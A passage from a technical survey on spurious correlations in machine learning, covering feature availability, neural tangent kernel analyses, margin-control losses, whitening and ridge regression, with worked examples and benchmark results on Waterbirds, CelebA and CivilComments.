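However, Mor and Carmon found that requiring a suitably larger margin for the rare class works better than discarding data. It lowers the error to about 0.6% with all 2,525 examples, and discarding common examples would then raise the error. Their formulas matched simulations closely and fitted experiments with fixed image features fairly well, but agreed only partly with results from fine-tuning a whole network. The formulas concern rare classes rather than spurious features, although the noise of the larger group causes similar trouble in both problems.

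Choosing which examples to keep may work better than discarding them at random. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* separately scores the difficulty of the invariant and spurious parts of each image, without group labels, and uses both scores to select a subset. On Waterbirds, standard training on the selected 10% of the data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percentage points over training on the full set.

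## Availability: features that a network learns easily

A network trained on photographs has to extract shape and background from pixels, and one may be much easier to extract than the other. Hermann and colleagues call this ease of extraction "availability". They distinguish it from "predictivity", which is how often a feature, used alone, gives the right training label.

In the earlier paper *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on an easy feature that predicted the correct label 65% of the time and a harder one that did so 90% of the time. Before training, a decoder could read the easy feature from the networks' activity with about 75% accuracy but could not read the harder one. The networks learned the easy feature first and relied on it less as they learned the harder one, but some reliance remained even though the harder feature was more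 predictive.

### Building features of known availability

Hermann and colleagues generate data in which they can set both properties. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, one per feature:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_{\text{inv}}, 1), \qquad z_{\text{sp}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_{\text{sp}}, 1).$$

Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, and it depends only on $\mu$. A predictivity of 0.90 requires $\mu = 1.28$, and 0.85 requires $\mu = 1.04$.

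The model never receives the hidden numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_{\text{inv}}\, z_{\text{inv}}\, u_{\text{inv}} + \alpha_{\text{sp}}\, z_{\text{sp}}\, u_{\text{sp}},$$

where $u_{\text{inv}}$ and $u_{\text{sp}}$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification. Raising it makes the feature take up more of the input without adding any information about the label. The second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature through one or more random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. The more layers there are, the more the model has to undo.

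The invariant feature in these experiments predicts the label correctly only 90% of the time, so even an ideal classifier gives the spurious feature some weight. The ideal weights on the invariant and spurious features are proportional to $\mu_{\text{inv}} - 0.6\mu_{\text{sp}}$ and $\mu_{\text{sp}} - 0.6\mu_{\text{inv}}$, respectively. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, these expressions equal 0.66 and 0.27. If the spurious feature's predictivity were 0.78, its ideal weight would be zero.

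To allow for this, Hermann and colleagues compare each trained model with the ideal classifier. They run both on a grid of 900 inputs that covers all combinations of the two features, including those in which the features disagree. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, a model's reliance on the spurious feature is

$$\text{reliance} = \left|\text{mean of } \hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_{\text{sp}})\right| - \left|\text{mean of } \hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_{\text{inv}})\right|.$$

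A model's reliance is 1 if it uses only the spurious feature, $-1$ if it uses only the invariant feature and 0 if it uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

A positive bias means that the model uses the spurious feature more than the ideal classifier does, but not necessarily more than it uses the invariant feature. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the ideal classifier's reliance is about $-0.67$, so a model favours the spurious feature only if its bias is above about 0.67.

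### What makes a feature available

The standard model in these experiments was an eight-layer fully connected network trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, it relied more on the more amplified one. It was still biased towards the spurious feature when that feature's predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the invariant feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. They show one trained network with a bias of 0.53. At a predictivity of 0.85, a bias of that size would be far from the ideal, but the network would still follow the invariant feature slightly more often than the spurious one.

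With the data fixed at those settings, deeper networks had more bias. Networks with purely linear hidden units had little bias, but networks with even a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, had a clear bias. Nesting also had the expected effect, with networks preferring a feature embedded through few layers to one embedded through many.

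In images, size is a natural counterpart of amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images that each contained a circle and a square at random positions. One feature set the circle's colour and the other set the square's. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as they enlarged the circle, up to five times its original size. At four times the size, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive than the square. This may help explain the cows and camels example, since the background usually fills more of a photograph than the animal does.

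Hermann and colleagues also tested this on Waterbirds. The bird matched the label in 99% of the training images, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. Accuracy on these birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, and when they removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it. The same changes affected a larger network that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, and had only its last layer retrained.

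These manipulations isolate availability less cleanly than the synthetic data do. Enlarging a bird makes its species easier to recognize, and blurring a lake may make it look like a field. Both changes could affect how much a network can learn from a feature as well as how easily it can learn that feature.

Availability also depends on the model. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) points out that availability is hard to define uniquely and lists several proposed definitions based on different ideas of simplicity. Paren used features whose difficulty is easy to control, where the label indicates whether the number of ones among a secret half of $d$ bits is odd or even. Increasing $d$ makes the feature less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive. Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) did better than fully connected networks when predictivity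 was low and worse when availability was low. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

More data can overcome a difference in availability. In one of Paren's tests, an 8-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 competed with a second feature of varying size and predictivity. Both kinds of network always used the more predictive feature when they had at least 80,000 examples. In another test, five short features were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted nearly the whole training set, but they mostly failed to use the perfect feature when it had 10 bits or more. They had presumably memorized much of the training set.

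### The neural tangent kernel

The size of a feature can matter to a network even though the network can rescale it with a single weight. Most theoretical explanations of this use the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

Consider one step of gradient descent on a single training example $x'$. The step changes the weights $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x')$, a list that gives the rate at which the output for $x'$ changes with each weight. Changing the weights also changes the output for any other input $x$, by an amount proportional to

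$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel. If it is large for two photographs, learning the label of one strongly changes the prediction for the other. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the input itself, so $K(x, x') = x \cdot x'$.

A network's kernel depends on its weights, so it changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that when the layers are infinitely wide, the kernel has a fixed form at the start and keeps it throughout training. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that a wide network's training therefore closely follows a convex problem, which is much easier to analyse.

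For the squared error, the consequences are simple. Let $r$ be the list of errors (label minus output) on the training examples, and let $K$ now stand for the table of kernel values between all pairs of them. With small steps,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K r.$$

An eigenvector $v$ of $K$ is a pattern of errors that $K$ only rescales, so that $Kv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The part of the error that follows this pattern shrinks independently of the rest:

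$$v \cdot r(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\, v \cdot r(0).$$

The rates can differ greatly. For 512 handwritten digits and a very wide network, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern has nearly the same output for every image. By the time training has removed 99% of the error along the first pattern, it has removed only about 10% along the second.

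In a linear model, each of these patterns is a projection of the inputs onto some direction, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the mean square of that projection. If two features are uncorrelated and otherwise alike, scaling one up by a factor of 64 makes its eigenvalue $64^2 = 4{,}096$ times as large, so the model learns to use it thousands of times faster than the other.

Training removes the error along a pattern faster when the pattern's eigenvalue is larger, but given enough time, the error along every pattern with a positive eigenvalue goes to zero. High availability therefore explains why a network uses the background early in training, but it does not by itself explain the bias of a fully trained network.

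### A theorem about amplification

Hermann and colleagues make such an argument for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. To make the integrals tractable, they assume that the variance within each class is very small. All cows then lie close to one point, $m = (\alpha_{\text{inv}}\mu_{\text{inv}},\ \alpha_{\text{sp}}\mu_{\text{sp}})$, and all camels close to $-m$. They also replace the kernel of the ReLU network with a quadratic approximation.

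They then rescale one feature of the class centre in the formula for the learned function and calculate how well the new function's outputs align with the old one's. The alignment $\gamma$ is 1 if the two sets of outputs are proportional. The sensitivity $\zeta$ to a feature is a derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to that feature's scale. They use the lowest-order derivative that distinguishes the two features.

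For linear networks, no derivative distinguishes the features, and Hermann and colleagues conclude that these networks have no availability bias. For ReLU networks, the first to do so is the ninth:

$$|\zeta_{\text{sp}}| - |\zeta_{\text{inv}}| = \frac{5670\,(m_{\text{sp}}\, m_{\text{inv}})^8\,(m_{\text{sp}}^2 - m_{\text{inv}}^2)}{\|m\|^{18}}.$$

The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and $\mu$. When the features are equally predictive, this is the more amplified one. When the invariant feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the spurious feature 0.85, the spurious feature only has to be amplified 1.24 times as much as the invariant one for the network to be more sensitive to it.

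The formula gives the direction of the effect, but the effect itself is tiny. For the approximate kernel, the alignment simplifies to

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tan^8(\theta/2)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the original class centre and the rescaled one. Doubling one of two equal features turns the centre by 18 degrees and lowers $\gamma$ by less than one part in a million. With the exact kernel for training both layers, the same calculation gives a drop of about 0.1%, in the same direction. Neither figure comes close to explaining the large biases in the experiments.

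A more serious problem is that the alignment is an average over the training distribution. When the variance is tiny, the two features agree on every training example, so the alignment does not measure what the network does when they conflict. This limitation matters most for the linear result. In this limit, training finds the linear function $m \cdot x/\|m\|^2$, up to a constant factor, whose weights on the hidden numbers are proportional to $\alpha^2\mu$. If the features are equally predictive and the spurious one has twice the amplification, it gets four times the weight. By the measure used in the experiments, this classifier would have a shortcut bias of 0.75. The theorem does not reveal this bias because any linear function without a constant term gives opposite outputs at $m$ and $-m$, so $\gamma$ is 1 whatever the weights are.

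Small variance also makes the classes nearly points, so both features predict the class correctly almost every time. This removes the difference in predictivity that the theorem is meant to weigh against availability. Hermann and colleagues tested their approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 examples, with both the quadratic and the true ReLU kernel, and the direction of the bias followed the same trend. But the standard deviation in this test was 0.01 and the centres were at least 1 from zero, whereas the classes in their main experiments overlap heavily.

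A simpler explanation for the low bias of their linear networks in practice is that the networks minimized squared error on overlapping classes. The linear function with the lowest squared error makes the same decisions as the ideal classifier, however much either feature is amplified, because the weights can exactly undo the amplification. A linear model trained for long enough should therefore have almost no shortcut bias.

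This is consistent with the earlier sections, where linear classifiers did favour a strong background. The data there were separable, so the implicit bias towards small weights determined the solution. That bias favours large features because they need only small weights, which is why the theorem of Puli and colleagues requires a large background scale $B$.

### Clusters of unequal size

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a different conclusion about linear networks. They observe that photographs in datasets such as Waterbirds cluster by background. In their model, cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, scattered around a centre $\mu_k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. Most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

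Their Proposition 3.1 gives the eigenvalues of the linear kernel for such data. Let $\bar\sigma^2 = \sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2$ be the average variance. If the centres are perpendicular to one another, the projection onto the direction of centre $k$ has the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2.$$

The eigenvalue along a direction is the mean square of the data's projection onto it. The scatter contributes $\bar\sigma^2$ in every direction, and cluster $k$ adds the squared length of its centre multiplied by the cluster's share of the examples. A linear network therefore learns the directions of large clusters first. When centres are close together rather than perpendicular, the directions that separate them have small eigenvalues. If a cow on grass looks much like a camel on grass, the network will be slow to distinguish them.

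Proposition 3.2 describes the function after training has converged. For the squared error and perpendicular centres, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

with a sign that matches the cluster's label. For example, suppose there are four clusters with centres of length 1. Cows on grass and camels on sand each make up 45% of the data, and cows on sand and camels on grass 5% each. The weight is then also the average margin of the examples in that cluster.

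| Variance | Weight for each large cluster | Weight for each small cluster | Errors in large clusters | Errors in small clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 16% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.91 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights depend on the variance because every example has some random scatter along each direction. Putting weight on a direction therefore adds noise to the output for every example, but only one cluster benefits. For a cluster with 5% of the data, the benefit justifies only a small weight. Without scatter, the weights add no noise, and the function can fit every cluster exactly, whatever its size.

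This example is a poor model of an invariant feature because its centres are perpendicular, so a cow on grass and a cow on sand have nothing in common. The same least-squares calculation works for the four-point dataset. With $B = 1$, an agreement rate of 90% and a variance of 0.5 added to both features, the best weights are 0.53 for shape and 0.25 for the background. As the variance approaches zero, so does the background weight. The background gets weight here because the added variance makes the shape noisy, which is the oldest explanation of spurious features.

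### Why the two papers disagree about linear models

Lim and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to variance. They call the small-variance assumption of Hermann and colleagues "somewhat risky" because real examples are widely scattered. The assumption also removes the effect that Lim and colleagues study, that of unequal cluster sizes. As the table shows, clusters containing 45% and 5% of the data have equal influence when there is almost no variance.

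In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, however, linear networks appeared nearly unbiased even though the variance was large. This is because Hermann and colleagues subtract an ideal classifier's reliance on a feature when they measure bias, whereas Lim and colleagues count all of the feature's influence. The function in Proposition 3.2 is the best linear predictor for the training distribution under squared error, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge when they note that the result holds for networks in general and does not need a constant kernel. By Hermann and colleagues' standard, most of this function's reliance on the spurious feature would count as justified.

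Both results can therefore be right. A linear network that has converged on noisy data uses the spurious feature about as much as the training data warrant, but this can still cause many errors in the minority group. Nonlinear networks add their own bias, and the experiments support this much more convincingly than the theorem does. Lim and colleagues also apply their analysis to training that penalizes large margins, which is relevant to whether a different loss would help.

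### Measuring availability in trained networks

The amplification of a background in a real photograph is unknown, so Lim and colleagues define availability through the kernel instead. Take a way of labelling the training examples, written as a list $g$ of $+1$s and $-1$s. Its availability is

$$A = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\, \|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The value is high if $g$ lies mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. In a small network trained on digits with a patch in the corner, the availability of the patch rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels wide. This agrees with the experiments on the size of circles and squares.

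The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which were based on the trained network's majority prediction for each group. The shortcut label on Waterbirds is "water bird" only for water birds in front of water, and on CelebA it is "blond" only for blond women. The table shows how much more available the shortcut labels were than the true labels after 1,000 training steps, averaged over five runs.

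| Dataset | Difference, logistic-type loss | Difference, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Coloured digits | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |
| Digits with a patch | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |

(The spread of 0.045 for Waterbirds may be a misprint, since Lim and colleagues describe the difference as consistent.)

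The differences for Waterbirds and CelebA agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. The two sets of labels for Waterbirds differ on only 1.3% of the training images, which is six or seven of the 500 images in a typical sample used to measure availability. The shortcut labels also change some positive labels to negative in datasets where most labels are already negative. This makes them closer to constant, and constant patterns tend to have very large eigenvalues, as they did for the handwritten digits. The shortcut labels could therefore be more available even if the background had no effect. The result for coloured digits is more convincing because the difference is larger and the two classes are of similar size.

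An experiment on images of cats and dogs shows how much availability depends on what a network has already learned. In the training set, most cats were dark and most dogs were light. When a ResNet-18 started from random weights, the shortcut label (dark or light) was more available than the true label (cat or dog), and the network's predictions followed the shortcut. When the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true label was more available and the network relied on it more.

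Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a larger eigenvalue does not always have more influence in the end. In their formulas, a longer cluster centre always raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight. For a cluster with 45% of the data and a variance of 0.5, increasing the length of the centre from 1 to 4 raises the eigenvalue from 0.95 to 7.7 but halves the weight, from 0.47 to 0.23. Whether influence falls depends partly on how one measures it. Because the inputs are four times as large, the average margin of the cluster's examples rises from 0.47 to 0.94. When the centres are perpendicular, this margin equals $1 - \bar\sigma^2/\lambda_k$, which increases with the eigenvalue.

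In a second case, which is harder to dismiss, Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. Labels based only on the background were less available than the true labels, and the network learned them later. Yet its final predictions matched the background labels better than the true ones. The network first classified every bird as a land bird, which is correct for 78% of the training images, and the true labels match that constant prediction more often than the background labels do.

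## Whether a different loss removes the shortcut

If gradient descent uses the background because it maximizes the margin, then a loss that leads to a different solution should prevent this, even with the same data and model. Puli and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss in their linear task, where the invariant feature equals the label but the max-margin classifier can still rely mostly on the background.

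### Equal margins

A max-margin classifier needs a margin of at least 1 on every training example, but some margins may be much larger than others. Puli and colleagues observe that a classifier using only a perfect invariant feature can give every example the same margin. They prove a converse for their task in Theorem 2. If a linear classifier gives exactly the same margin $b > 0$ to all $n$ training examples, and each example has $d < n$ input numbers, then with probability 1 the classifier has weight $b$ on the invariant feature and zero on everything else.

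Equal margins impose $n$ linear equations on $d$ weights, and putting weight $b$ on the invariant feature solves them all. Any other solution would have to differ from this one by a nonzero set of weights whose output is zero on every training example. No such set exists if the training data include at least one exception, because the noise features are random and there are more examples than weights.

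In the case calculated in the section on memorization, with 1,000 examples, 20 exceptions and $d = 800$, the max-margin classifier gets under 1% of new minority examples right, while the equal-margin classifier gets all of them right.

The guarantee disappears once $d$ exceeds $n$. The background can then give each majority example a margin of 1 and each exception a margin of $-1$, while the noise features add 2 to each exception and nothing to the rest. This solution also makes all margins equal. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as a penalty on the weights, must determine which equal-margin solution is learned.

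The theorem also requires the invariant feature to be proportional to the label, which is a stronger condition than determining the label. In the earlier example with uneven shapes, the shape signal is 1 for majority animals and 4 for minority ones, so a linear classifier that uses only shape cannot give them equal margins. The only weights that give every animal a margin of 1 are those of the max-margin solution, 0.4 on shape and 0.3 on the background, so a loss that favours equal margins would leave that solution's errors unchanged. A deep network could map both shape values to the same output, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

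### Losses with a preferred margin

The logistic loss always falls as the margin grows. Puli and colleagues use four "margin control" losses, which fall up to some margin and then rise. With $m = y f(x)$ for the margin and $\ell(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for the logistic loss, they are:

- **Damped loss:** $\ell\big(m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))\big)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $T$ is a constant. The damped margin peaks at $0.278T$, when the actual margin is about $1.278T$. (The paper gives $0.278T$ as the actual margin, which seems to be a slip.)
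- **Stitched loss:** $\ell(m)$ up to a threshold $u$, and $\ell(2u - m)$ beyond it. Overshooting the threshold costs as much as falling short by the same amount.
- **Logarithmic penalty:** $\ell(m) + \lambda \ln(1 + f(x)^2)$.
- **Squared penalty:** $\ell(m) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$. This is known as spectral decoupling and comes from work on gradient starvation, the slowing of one feature's learning because another has already reduced the loss.

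With the squared penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.63. For an example with a margin of 3, the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.25 and training lowers the margin, whereas under the logistic loss training would still raise it slightly. Weight on the background raises majority margins and lowers minority ones, so the two groups cannot both have a margin of 1.63 unless something else offsets the difference. With a perfect invariant feature and too little noise to memorize the exceptions, the only way to give both groups that margin is to shift weight from the background to the invariant feature.

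The margin-control losses reached 100% accuracy on the reversed test set in the two simulations from the section on memorization where standard training did worse than chance, one with a linear model and one with a small network. The linear model needed fewer than 5,000 passes through the data. Among ordinary penalties on the weights, the very small one described earlier raised accuracy only to about 50%, and larger ones made it worse than no penalty. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the large scale of the background, which makes it the better feature to use when the weights are tightly limited.

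### Photographs and online comments

Puli and colleagues then trained deep networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. They compared their losses with two methods that use a first network's predictions to train a second. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that the first network got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast trains the second network to represent examples with the same label similarly when the first network's predictions suggest that they differ in the spurious feature.

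The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. For the first number in each cell, the researchers chose the settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. For the second, they chose them using only class labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
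| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Squared penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss did better than standard training on every dataset, and without group labels they all beat both two-stage methods too. They are also faster, taking about 20 minutes per pass on CelebA, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast. Their advantage on CelebA with group labels is uncertain because the two runs of standard training had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

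Some of the improvement may come from tuning. Because the classes differ in size, Puli and colleagues gave each class its own settings in the new losses. They also found that the results of standard training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay strength. The best standard model used large values of both and was stopped after 13 passes through the data, when the loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. They suggest that such settings keep margins from growing and so imitate margin control. That fits their account, but a loss of 0.4 also means that training stopped before the network had fitted its training set, and so before it could memorize many exceptions.

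### Whitening the features

Another way to remove the preference for the background is to change the inputs and keep the loss. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the directions in which the data vary. The covariance matrix of the centred inputs has eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ for each, which is the variance of the data along it. Let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight along direction $k$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so that $v_k^2$ is the variance that this direction contributes to the output. The max-margin problem then becomes

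$$\min_v \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y\, v \cdot z \ge 1 \text{ for every training example,}$$

where $z$ is the input with each direction rescaled to variance 1. Producing a given amount of output is cheap along directions of high variance and expensive along the others. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the background's variance is about 100 and the invariant feature's is 1, so the same contribution to the output costs about 100 times less when it comes from the background.

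Whitening means training on $z$ instead of $x$, which makes every $\lambda_k$ equal to 1 and reduces the objective to $\sum_k v_k^2$, the variance of the output. For centred data, this is also the average squared margin, up to a constant factor. The whitened max-margin classifier therefore has the smallest average squared margin among classifiers whose margins are at least 1. If some classifier gives every example a margin of exactly 1, the whitened max-margin classifier does too. Holstege and colleagues combine this with Theorem 2 to prove that, in the task with a perfect invariant feature and $d$ below $n$, the whitened max-margin classifier has weight 1 on the invariant feature and zero elsewhere.

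They also prove a result for more noise features than examples. Shape and background each have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the background has scale $B$, and $\rho = 2p - 1$ is its correlation with the label before the noise. As the number of examples $n$ and the number of noise features $q$ grow with $q/n$ approaching a constant above 1, the whitened weights approach

$$w_{\text{inv}} \to \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad B\,w_{\text{sp}} \to \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

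The scale $B$ no longer affects how much the background contributes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, the limits are 0.97 for shape and 0.02 for the background.

Convergence to these limits can be slow. The simulations used $n = 1{,}000$, $B = 5$ and noise vectors with an average squared length of 400. For 2,000 features, the formula in the proof gives contributions of about 0.64 and 0.28 at this sample size, which would classify about 93% of new minority examples correctly. The simulations broadly agree. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and remained much better than standard training when there were more.

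When the two numbers were about equal, plain whitening did badly because some noise directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and rescaling them to variance 1 makes them easy to use for memorization. Holstege and colleagues avoid most of this problem by adjusting the estimated eigenvalues before whitening.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a trained network's internal representation. They chose the penalty on the probe's weights without using group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Probes on whitened features relied less on high-variance directions on all three datasets. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the negation words in MultiNLI may not correspond to high-variance directions, and that a classifier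 may need those words to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Less reliance on high-variance directions does not reliably mean less reliance on the background. One control was standardization, which rescales each coordinate to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between coordinates in place. It also reduced the reliance on high-variance directions, though less than whitening did. Yet on Waterbirds whitening beat standardization by 23.6 points, so standardized features must have done about 10 points worse than untouched ones.

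Whitening helped less when added to methods that already target spurious features. On Waterbirds, it improved two of three such methods, one that fits the probe to a group-balanced sample and one that gives more weight to examples the network got wrong. Elsewhere it made no significant difference in worst-group accuracy, except for a loss of 0.8 points in one case.

### What a strong penalty converges to

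Lim and colleagues object that a classifier can depend on the shortcut even when training keeps the margins small. In linear networks trained with the squared penalty, the ratios between the weights approach those of a network trained with the squared error as $\lambda$ goes to infinity (their Corollary 3.3).

This follows from expanding the logistic loss for small values of the margin $m$. A strong penalty makes all outputs small, so the loss is close to $\ln 2 - m/2$, and training minimizes the average of $-m/2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$. The squared error, $(y - f(x))^2 = 1 - 2m + f(x)^2$, has the same two terms with different weights. Changing the weights rescales the solution without changing its direction, so the decision boundary is the same. For the same reason, adding the penalty to a squared-error loss does not change the boundary.

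The squared error can also be written as $(1 - m)^2$, so it too is a loss with a preferred margin of 1. Whitening is also related to least squares. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model on centred data, the squared output penalty is equivalent to an ordinary weight penalty on whitened data. The limits in their theorem are the least-squares weights for shape and background. Whether these methods remove the shortcut therefore depends largely on the least-squares solution for the data.

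Consider a shape feature equal to the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.05, and a background of $\pm 1$ that is right 99% of the time. The shape has the wrong sign in only about 4 examples per million. The least-squares weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.05 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{inv}} \\ w_{\text{sp}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.98 \end{pmatrix},$$

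which gives 0.44 for shape and 0.55 for the background. A typical minority example has a margin of $0.44 - 0.55 = -0.11$, and the classifier gets about 86% of minority examples wrong. Without the noise, the entry 1.05 becomes 1 and the weights are exactly 1 and 0, in agreement with Theorem 2.

Under least squares, the background fits the label better than the shape does because squared error depends on how far a feature's values are from the label, not on how often they have the wrong sign. A shape value of 1.3 or 0.7 identifies the label unambiguously but still adds squared error. Predicting from shape alone leaves an average squared error of 0.048, compared with 0.040 for the background alone.

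The logistic loss treats the same data very differently. The next table gives the best weights for unlimited data as the output penalty increases.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Shape weight | Background weight | New minority examples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4.6 | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 15% |
| Without limit | In the ratio 0.44 to 0.55 | | 14% |

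In this example, the penalty creates the shortcut. Maximizing the margin on a finite sample would be much less harmful. On a typical training set of 1,000 examples, the max-margin classifier puts only about a fifth as much weight on background as on shape, and it classifies almost all new minority examples correctly.

The theorem of Holstege and colleagues assumes that shape and background are equally noisy, which excludes this case. Under that assumption, the formula always gives shape the larger contribution. But the same proof works for unequal noise, and when shape is noisy and background is exact, it gives weights of 0.44 on shape and $0.55/B$ on background.

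Lim and colleagues checked the corollary on four clusters of points with a small nonlinear network. At $\lambda = 1$, the boundary matched the one from the squared error. They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds with the logistic loss, the squared error and the squared penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$. Under all three, the network's test predictions matched the true labels about 82% of the time and the shortcut labels described earlier about 83% of the time. On coloured digits, a small network scored about 92% under every loss, compared with more than 98% when trained on plain digits.

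These results seem to conflict with the gain of nearly 10 points that Puli and colleagues got from the squared penalty on Waterbirds, but Lim and colleagues used one fixed penalty instead of tuning it for each class, and they report average rather than worst-group accuracy. Their experiments show that the penalty does not automatically remove the shortcut, but leave open whether the preference for wide margins is harmful.

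### Ridge regression

The least-squares example has no penalty on the weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the weights. In their model, the input has a core part and a spurious part, each a list of $d$ numbers. The label is a weighted sum of the core numbers plus random noise. The spurious part is correlated with the core part but adds no information about the label once the core part is known.

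They measure the learned spurious correlation by swapping the foreground. For example, they replace the boat in a picture of a boat on blue water with an object from an unrelated picture, then compute the model's output. The measure $\mathcal{C}$ is the covariance between this output and the original picture's label over many such swaps. Only the background still connects the output to the label, so $\mathcal{C}$ is zero for a model that ignores the background.

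Without a penalty, and with enough examples to determine the weights, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average over the label noise. Least squares recovers the true weights plus an error that is unrelated to the background. The background adds no information beyond the shape here because the noise distorts the label. In the previous example, the noise distorted the shape, so the background carried information about the label that the shape lacked.

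With a penalty, $\mathcal{C}$ is close to a fixed formula when $n$ and $d$ are both large. The formula depends on the true weights, the covariance matrix of the inputs and an effective penalty $\tau$, which grows with $\lambda$. For one core feature of variance 1 and one spurious feature of variance $B^2$ with correlation $\rho$ between them, it becomes

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\rho^2 B^2}{\tau + 1 + B^2 + (1-\rho^2)B^2/\tau}.$$

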